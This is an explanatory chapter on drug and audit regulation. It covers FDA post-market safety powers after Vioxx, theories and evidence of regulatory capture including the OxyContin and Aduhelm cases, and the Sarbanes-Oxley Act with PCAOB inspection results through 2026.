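Before 2007 the FDA could ask a company for a new safety study, but in most cases it could not order one, and it could not dictate the wording of a label. It could threaten to withdraw a drug's approval, but withdrawal would have taken the drug from the patients it helped as well as those it harmed. After receiving the VIGOR results in mid-2000, the agency negotiated with Merck until April 2002 before the label described the heart risk. It also sent Merck a warning letter in 2001 for playing down the heart attacks in its marketing.

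The FDA's limited power was part of the problem, but the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* noted that many critics also thought the agency was not fully using the authority it had.

David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, made a harsher charge before the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004, estimating that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He reached that range by applying the risks seen in Merck's trials to the number of prescriptions, so its accuracy depends on whether ordinary patients faced the same risks as those in the trials. Graham also said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about the drug, but they disputed this.

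Graham's most important argument was that the office that approved new drugs also decided what to do about dangers found later, so it had to admit its own mistakes, while the drug safety office could only advise. He named five other drugs he thought needed a closer look. Two, Bextra and Meridia, later left the market because of safety problems, but two others, Crestor and Serevent, are still on sale. Graham saw real dangers that his agency was slow to act on, though he was not right every time.

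### Whether the 2007 Act worked

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The act let the FDA order a company to run a study after approval if there was evidence of a serious risk. The FDA could also set a timetable for negotiating a label change and impose the change if the company refused. Congress told the agency to build a system that searches medical records and insurance claims for signs of harm, and allowed it to fine companies that broke the rules.

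The fullest test so far is *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, published online by JAMA Internal Medicine in December 2025. They followed all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, and recorded when the agency first withdrew each one for safety reasons, added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication. It took such a step within five years for 34 of the 164 drugs approved before the Act took effect in March 2008 (20.7%), and for 57 of the 396 approved afterwards (14.4%).

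After Doernberg and colleagues adjusted for differences between the drugs, the time to the first safety action did not differ significantly before and after the Act. They estimated that it took 40% as long after the Act, but the confidence interval ran from 15% to 107%, which is too wide to show whether the law worked. Safety actions are also an ambiguous measure of success, because fewer of them might mean that approved drugs were safer or that the FDA was noticing fewer problems.

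Among the 91 drugs on which the FDA acted within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant difference. *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, in AJMC, reports that the researchers saw this as a sign that the new powers were effective and suggested the power over labels as a possible cause, though they warned that their study could not establish cause. The comparison leaves out drugs on which the FDA acted after five years or never, so it cannot show whether the agency became quicker at dealing with dangers in general.

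Drugs for which the FDA ordered a further study had their first safety action in about a third of the time it took for other drugs. The orders may have produced useful evidence, but the FDA issues them for drugs it already suspects, so these drugs would probably have had earlier problems anyway.

A power also deters less if nobody expects the agency to use it. About ten years after the Act, an FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the agency had sent warnings but had never fined a company for failing to do a required safety study. Even so, the Act fixed a gap, because in a case like Vioxx the FDA could now order a placebo-controlled trial and would not have to spend almost two years bargaining over a label. The agency still relies on companies to run most of those trials and report the results honestly.

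### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee program expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA confirmed on 20 May 2026 that its negotiations with the industry had ended, and in August it published a proposed commitment letter for 2028 to 2032. The agency accepted comments until 16 October and must review them before sending its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Akin in *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

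Under a proposal described in Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA could extend a review deadline once if inspectors find faults at a factory and the company responds. This would give reviewers an alternative to refusing the drug or rushing the review, but the provision covers only manufacturing problems, not doubts about a drug's safety.

The letter also proposes that an outside body assess first-round reviews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this because it thinks the FDA initially turns down too many drugs that it later approves. An assessment limited to unnecessary refusals would miss cases in which the FDA approves a drug too soon or acts too late on signs of harm, the errors that worried Carpenter and Graham.

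Congress still has to pass the renewal. The Democrats won the November elections and will control Congress from January 2027. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects them to hold more oversight hearings but also to defend the FDA's normal procedures more firmly. In mid-November the agency still had no confirmed commissioner. If the law lapses, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers. Legislators who want tougher safety rules can therefore try to attach them to the bill, but they also have a reason not to delay it for long.

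## Regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate

Critics accuse the FDA of serving drug companies, even though a company cannot take its application to a rival agency and the fee it pays does not depend on the decision. They say much the same of bank supervisors and oil-rig inspectors. They call this *regulatory capture*, a term people use for bribery, for an official's hope of a better-paid job, and for a shared outlook among people who went to the same schools.

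### How an industry acquires regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a small group with a lot at stake will beat a large group whose members each have little at stake. He estimated that American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year or more and were worth about $2.5 billion to the industry. With roughly 200 million Americans at the time, the cost was about $25 each a year. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but refiners had a strong incentive to. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would face ten organised opponents, while the public would hardly notice the savings.

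In Stigler's account, industries get regulation in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. They often prefer rules that keep out competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new long-distance carrier to start since its creation in 1938.

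Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because a state that cared only about its roads would also have kept heavy trucks off the poor ones.

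*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that the winning industry does not get everything it wants, because each gain provokes more opposition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator sets the price of a product that costs $10 to make. The industry would earn the most, $100 million, at a price of $20. At $19 it would earn $99 million, so the last dollar adds only $1 million of profit but annoys every buyer. If each $1 increase in price loses the regulator as much political support as $8 million of profit gains her, she will stop at $16, where the industry earns $84 million, because going from $15 to $16 adds $9 million of profit but going to $17 would add only $7 million.

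A regulator who cares only about political support will therefore still give buyers something. This makes favouritism harder to recognise, because a price of $16 might also be an honest compromise.

### Regulators who share the industry's outlook

Stigler and Peltzman described officials who trade favours for support. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described regulators who help an industry while believing that they serve the public. He thought this might explain why American agencies loosened so many rules for banks before 2007.

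Kwak suggested that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other people then offered them more money.

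These are small effects in artificial settings, and nobody has measured them in a bank regulator's office. Kwak offers an anecdote instead. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive mistook a man from the bank's regulator for one of the agency's staff. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that culture decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded the point completely. He still thinks cultural capture is worth guarding against, since rules that stop only bribery do nothing about other kinds of influence.

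### A standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on the FDA's review deadlines, and the historian David Moss thought that scholars and journalists had become careless about the charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, defined capture as a process that "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should

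- say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence of regulatory capture to a neighbour's report that a son argued with his father days before the father's murder. The police would want to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on the argument alone. A much-quoted example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what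 Olney expected, not what the commission did.

Stigler proposed working out a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak when the industry reduces a rule's value to the public but the public is still better off keeping the rule. For example, if a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public and the industry gets it watered down to $60 million, abolishing it would cost the public the remaining $60 million. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for industry influence that weakens rules or their enforcement instead of creating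 barriers against competitors. Most modern accusations of capture are of this kind.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition exceptionally demanding and notes that they doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find proof of industry intent and action elusive. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. That is reasonable for a scholar deciding what to publish, but a legislature deciding whether officials should wait a year before joining a company they regulated can act on a risk without waiting for proof, as it does when it bans judges from hearing their relatives' cases.

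### Staff who change sides

Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. In *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA and found that 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. These figures do not show how the officials behaved while they were regulators. An official who hopes for an industry job might go easy on a future employer, or she might be tough because a firm will pay more for someone who has shown that she knows the rules and can win.

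DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested both ideas on 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 of the SEC's civil cases over misstated accounts. Lawyers who later left for private law firms generally got tougher results, measured by the share of losses recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC showed some signs of leniency.

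Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) reports the reverse at the US patent office, where examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had been too generous rather than that the firms had better inventions.

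One plausible reason for the difference is how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer builds her reputation in public, in cases against the firms that might hire her. A patent examiner makes thousands of decisions that almost nobody reads, so the applicant is often the only one who notices a favour. In the honesty condition, p × V > g, the lawyer's gain from leniency (g) may be negative, while the examiner's is positive and his chance of detection (p) is tiny. Neither study used random assignment, and people who plan to leave an agency may differ from those who stay. Together, the two studies are still good evidence against treating every job move as a sign of capture.

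### Advisers with ties to drug companies

Before a difficult drug decision, the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts, though it need not follow their votes. Many of the best-qualified experts have worked for drug companies.

In February 2005, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, an FDA advisory committee of 32 considered whether it and similar painkillers should be on sale. The New York Times reported that ten members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. The committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return and 17 to 13 that a similar drug, Bextra, should stay on the market. Nine of the ten voted in favor of the drug each time. Without the ten, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against Vioxx and 12 to 8 against Bextra. Despite these votes, Merck never brought Vioxx back, and the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra two months later.

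That meeting was unusual. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any vote the study examined.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, against 52% for members generally. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone voted for its drug about 84% of the time. Members who also had ties to its competitors were no more favourable than anyone else. The payments need not have changed anyone's mind, because drug companies may hire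 experts who already think well of their products. The effect on a patient relying on the vote is similar either way, because the company has helped to select some of the voters' opinions.

### Dependence on the industry's information

Regulators also depend on companies for information, which can be incomplete, as Merck's death counts for Vioxx were. Kwak describes an even closer dependence in finance, where the SEC let the largest investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. In exchange, the SEC gained new powers to supervise the banks but made essentially no use of them.

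Interest groups can also flood an agency with complex submissions, a practice that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak cites, calls "information capture". American agencies are exposed to this because they must consider every comment the public submits on a proposed rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared public comments with the final rules of several American agencies. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

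This pattern favours the industry, but it falls short of the third part of the proof. A company that must follow a rule often knows best which clause cannot work, and an agency that corrects the clause has learnt something. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, interviewed people in finance and regulation anonymously and concluded that it is hard to classify these relationships objectively as either essential or corrupting. Its members benefit from close relations with regulators, but the difficulty is real, because someone outside the agency would have to know the subject well enough to tell a useful correction from a self-serving one.

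### The OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma. The original label said that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) describes this sentence as the centre of Purdue's marketing to doctors. The reasoning was that a drug that enters the blood slowly gives less of a high, but anyone who crushed the tablet got the whole dose at once.

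Two parts of the proof are fairly easy to establish. The public interest required that a label claim only what the evidence supported, and a Purdue doctor agreed under oath that the company had given the FDA no study showing a lower risk of abuse. The FDA still allowed a claim that helped Purdue sell the drug. In 2001 the agency removed the claim and added a boxed warning.

The third part is harder to establish. The same Purdue doctor testified that he believed somebody at the FDA had added the phrase on their own initiative. In a statement published by Marketplace, Purdue said this matches the recollection of Curtis Wright, the FDA's medical reviewer for OxyContin. If they are right, the sentence was a bad mistake but not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the industry did not bring it about. But neither witness was independent. ProMarket reports that Wright was working for Purdue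 when he testified in 2003.

Purdue hired Wright in 1998, after he had worked briefly at another drug company. Federal prosecutors wrote in a 2006 memo that his first-year pay was at least $379,000, about three times his previous salary, according to Bustle, which draws on the journalist Patrick Radden Keefe's reporting. Keefe also reported that, according to the memo, Purdue staff had spent several days in a rented room near the FDA helping Wright write parts of his review. If this is right, it is strong evidence that Purdue acted to influence the review. But no court tested the memo's claims, and prosecutors never charged Wright. No public evidence shows that Purdue offered him a job before he finished the review.

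Purdue's conduct after approval is much better documented. In 2007 it admitted that it had trained its sales staff to present OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to misuse than competing opioids, according to Advisory Board (2018), which cites a New York Times report. A Justice Department statement reproduced by Public Citizen describes training graphs that exaggerated how much steadier the drug's level in the blood was. This proves that Purdue exploited the label, but not that it obtained the label by improper influence. The evidence also concerns only one reviewer and one drug, while the definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

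### Aduhelm

Aduhelm was an antibody that the drug company Biogen developed to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted they would fail. Months later it announced that, in a larger set of data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

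In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The agency's statisticians also opposed approval. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets it accept an early marker of benefit while the company runs another trial. The marker was the reduction in amyloid, which the FDA had told the committee it was not using as evidence of effectiveness. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only in early stages. Three advisers resigned, and within weeks the FDA narrowed the label.

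*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by two committees of the House of Representatives, describes how Biogen and the FDA had worked together. The FDA counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with Biogen in the year from July 2019, and the investigators found others that it had not recorded. FDA and Biogen staff wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisers, who would normally receive separate ones. The news site STAT had reported in 2021 that Biogen ran an internal campaign, "Project Onyx", to win the agency over, and that a Biogen executive had met the head of the FDA's neuroscience office privately at a conference in May 2019.

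The law supplies a usable standard for the first part of the proof, since the FDA may approve a drug on a marker only if the marker is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Whether policy moved away from that standard is disputed, but the advisers' vote, the late change of approval route and the overbroad label all suggest that it did. In the FDA's favour, a later trial of a similar antibody, lecanemab, found 27% less decline than with placebo, so the belief that clearing amyloid might help was not absurd. But the FDA did not have that result in 2021 and had to judge Aduhelm on the data available then.

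The evidence of industry action is stronger than for OxyContin's label, because Biogen set out to persuade the agency and had extraordinary access while it did so. But there is no proof that this access caused the approval. Patients' groups had campaigned hard for the drug, and FDA officials wanted a treatment for a disease that no existing drug slowed. The agency, not Biogen, turned to the accelerated route after months of reviewing the drug for ordinary approval. An official who had never met Biogen's staff privately might have made the same choice. The FDA said in its defence that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. Aduhelm's approval comes closer to the standard than OxyContin's label does, but a fair-minded reader could still attribute it to bad judgement.

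### Why capture is alleged more often than shown

Sceptics of the research on capture have a good case. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter's chapter on evidence, lists other reasons why an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes. For example, both the industry and the public may benefit when a useful drug reaches patients sooner. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter find the old view that firms always capture their regulators increasingly hard to defend. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a retrospective on Stigler's article, also judge that he exaggerated the power of business over regulators.

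The scarcity of proof is only partly reassuring, however. An industry that influences a regulator through dinners and job prospects leaves few documents, and most of what is publicly known about Purdue and Biogen came from lawsuits, prosecutors, journalists and congressional subpoenas. Some agencies may therefore look clean only because nobody has investigated them.

Close contact with industry also has value. The FDA meets companies before their large trials begin, and can tell them that a trial is too small or measures the wrong thing before thousands of patients enrol. A regulator that refused such meetings would receive worse evidence. Hiring from industry brings in people who know where a company's weak points are, and the FAA needs engineers with that knowledge to assess flight-control software. But experts protect the public only if managers listen to them. A 2020 House investigation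 found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

The House committees that investigated Aduhelm recommended that the FDA record all its substantive contacts with companies and set rules for when its staff may write a joint document with a company. They did not ask the agency to stop talking to companies. The FDA could also use records of these contacts to show that a decision came from its own reviewers.

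## Repairing company audits: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An auditor examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to buy this opinion. Until 2002, the company's managers usually chose and paid the auditor, and no public body routinely inspected the work. Congress changed much of this after the energy company Enron collapsed, so there are now more than twenty years of evidence on whether the reforms worked.

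### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its own accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts every year. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They decided to keep it, and according to an internal email, its fees might reach $100 million a year. Around the same time, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen took him off the Enron work.

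Under the honesty condition, p × V > g, Andersen should have been strict, because the $52 million Enron paid it was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on Enron, so he had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. Consulting also gave clients a less visible way to put pressure on their auditors. Coffee argued that a company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose the change and may alarm investors, but it can cut the auditor's consulting work without anyone noticing.

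Andersen's earlier failures had cost it little. In June 2001 it paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Most of its other large clients stayed.

In October 2001, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents, knowing that the SEC was asking about Enron. They stopped in November, after the SEC sent a subpoena. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the staff knew they were doing wrong. By then the firm had almost no business left. Its collapse showed that a major auditor could be put out of business, but it also left only four firms able to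 audit the largest companies, which makes the threat of closing another one less believable.

### What the Act changed

In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to misstating $3.8 billion of expenses. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. Each of its main provisions addressed a different weakness:

| Weakness before 2002 | What the Act changed |
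|---|---|
| Audit firms reviewed one another | A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects them |
| Auditors sold consulting to the companies they audited | They may not sell audit clients certain listed services, such as bookkeeping, valuations and designing financial computer systems |
| Partners worked with the same client for many years | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years |
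| Managers chose the auditor | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work |
| Executives could claim not to know what was in the accounts | The chief executive and finance chief certify them, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones |
| Outsiders knew little about how a company produced its figures | Managers report each year on internal controls, the checks that catch errors and fraud, and at larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on them |

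The first and most fundamental change was to replace the old system of peer review with oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under peer review, Deloitte had given Andersen a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, and can fine or bar auditors. People who want an overseer for the auditors of AI companies often take the PCAOB as their model.

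The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and securities brokers. For 2026 the fee came to $306.0 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, according to an SEC announcement reproduced in SEC (2026). A company cannot withhold the money or choose a different inspector, so the board does not risk losing clients. But it depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget.

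Under the Act, the audited company still pays for its audit, and the directors who hire the auditor sit on that company's board. They have a legal duty to its shareholders and less reason than the finance chief to want flattering accounts, but they too may prefer an auditor who doesn't cause trouble. Individual audit partners must rotate, but firms need not, so a firm can keep a client for decades. In 2011 the PCAOB asked whether companies should have to change firms periodically. Companies and auditors objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

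Congress may also have banned some consulting services that did not make audits worse. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audit, two of the banned services. The study covers accounts from before the Act, when researchers could get fee data only from the audit firms. It does not rule out the quiet threat that Coffee described, because an auditor could give in to a client without the company ever having to correct its accounts.

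### Did audits get better?

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are the most obvious measure. They rose to a peak of roughly 1,800 in 2006, then fell to about 500 a year by the late 2010s, according to the data firm Audit Analytics. The early rise is probably a good sign, since companies and auditors were examining internal controls for the first time and finding old mistakes. The fall is harder to interpret. Accounts may have improved, but there were also fewer listed companies, and restatements would also fall if auditors stopped looking for errors.

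Studies of the inspections themselves give stronger evidence. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some governments, including China's, had refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the comparison is fairly good because auditors in both groups worked under the same American standards.

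In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in companies' profits after inspections began. Inspections apparently led investors to trust the figures more, but the price response doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

More than 600 small firms also stopped auditing public companies after the Act. DeFond and Lennox (2011), who counted these exits in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, judged the firms that left to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

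The published inspection reports seem to have had less effect on which firms companies hired. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not move away from audit firms with worse reports. The reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, so shareholders cannot learn from them whether the audit they relied on was bad. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality control also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In terms of the honesty condition, inspections raised the chance of detection, but firms still lost little future business when inspectors found bad audits.

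### The cost to small companies

Many audit costs are the same whatever the size of the company. The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. For a company with revenue of $20 million, the higher rate comes to $228,000 a year. Small companies had always paid proportionally more, so the Act caused only some of this gap.

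Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, isolated the effect of the rule on internal controls by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth $75 million or more had to comply years before smaller ones, but those near the threshold were otherwise much alike. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the rule reduced their market value overall, so investors evidently thought the better reporting was not worth its cost.

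In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below that line from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, and later exemptions covered many larger companies. The exemptions went to the part of the market where audits are weakest. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 56% of the audits they examined at small American firms outside the global networks, compared with 20% at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). But restoring the requirement would mean paying those same small firms for more work that they might do badly.

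### Two failures under inspection

Inspections give auditors reason to be careful with every client only if the auditors do not know which audits the inspectors will choose. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 companies and inspectors examine 60 of them. Cutting corners on any audit is risky if nobody at the firm knows which 60 will be examined, but a firm that has the list can make those 60 files look good and neglect the rest.

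In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him, and other people at the board later leaked more. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and its partners used the information to review audits they had already signed and improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. The scheme came out in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed the head of its audit practice and several others, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by staff on training exams. Some of the PCAOB staff who leaked the information wanted jobs at KPMG.

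BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, kept working after failing inspections. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of deliberately violating auditing standards in work that its clients used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner paid $14 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred them from auditing public companies.

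The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists BF Borgers among eight firms, none in a global network, that the PCAOB inspected in 2023 because they each had more than 100 public clients. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 53% of the audits they examined at these firms. When failure is that common, a fraudulent auditor may be hard to tell from an incompetent one. Borgers's clients needed an audit opinion to keep their shares on the market, so the opinion was a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense. Some clients may have wanted only the signature, but others paid for an audit they never got.

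### What the deficiency rate measures

Each year the PCAOB inspects audits whose opinions have already been published and reports how many had a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be right, but often the only way to find out is for the auditor to do the missing work.

The rates below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), except the Big Four rates for 2020 and 2021, which come from its *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

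| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The table probably makes American audits look worse than they are, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random. The rate can also change because inspectors become stricter, choose harder cases or examine more small firms.

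The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8% for 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY's rate fell the most, from 46% in 2022 (Brasseur, 2024) to 37% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The next two firms by size, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved but still had deficiencies in about a third of the audits inspected.

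George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that auditing improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), he calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's about one time in 14,000. If the earlier improvement had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. He also notes that the board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. Firms may contest a draft report before it becomes final, and the board can remove findings without telling the public. The board's new chairman and his chief of staff used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals. Kramer asks whether they stepped aside from decisions about EY.

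He admits that his suspicion rests on "piling one speculation on top of another". The earlier figures weaken it further. Deloitte's rate was 4% in 2020 and PwC's was below 4% in 2021, so a very low rate is not new. The Big Four's rate also rose by ten percentage points between 2021 and 2022, nearly as much as it fell in 2025. Working conditions during the pandemic may explain that rise, but a new board with tougher views on enforcement also took over at the start of 2022. Changes in how strict the inspectors were may have pushed the rate up then and down now. Independent inspectors could repeat a random sample of the inspections, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, which would help to distinguish better auditing from more lenient inspection. The Act's secrecy rules prevent outsiders from doing this.

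### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then changed the board without a new law by replacing all but one of its members. In January 2026 it named as chairman Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). It also approved a 2026 budget for the board of $362.1 million, 9.4% below the previous year's, which cut the board chairman's pay by 52%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described his agency's oversight as a check on the board's "considerable authority" over audit firms.

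In June 2026 the board proposed dropping parts of a quality-control standard that it had adopted in 2024 but not yet put into effect. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that one of those parts would have required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Disciplinary actions had already fallen from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, though Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that 37 is close to the average for the previous five years.

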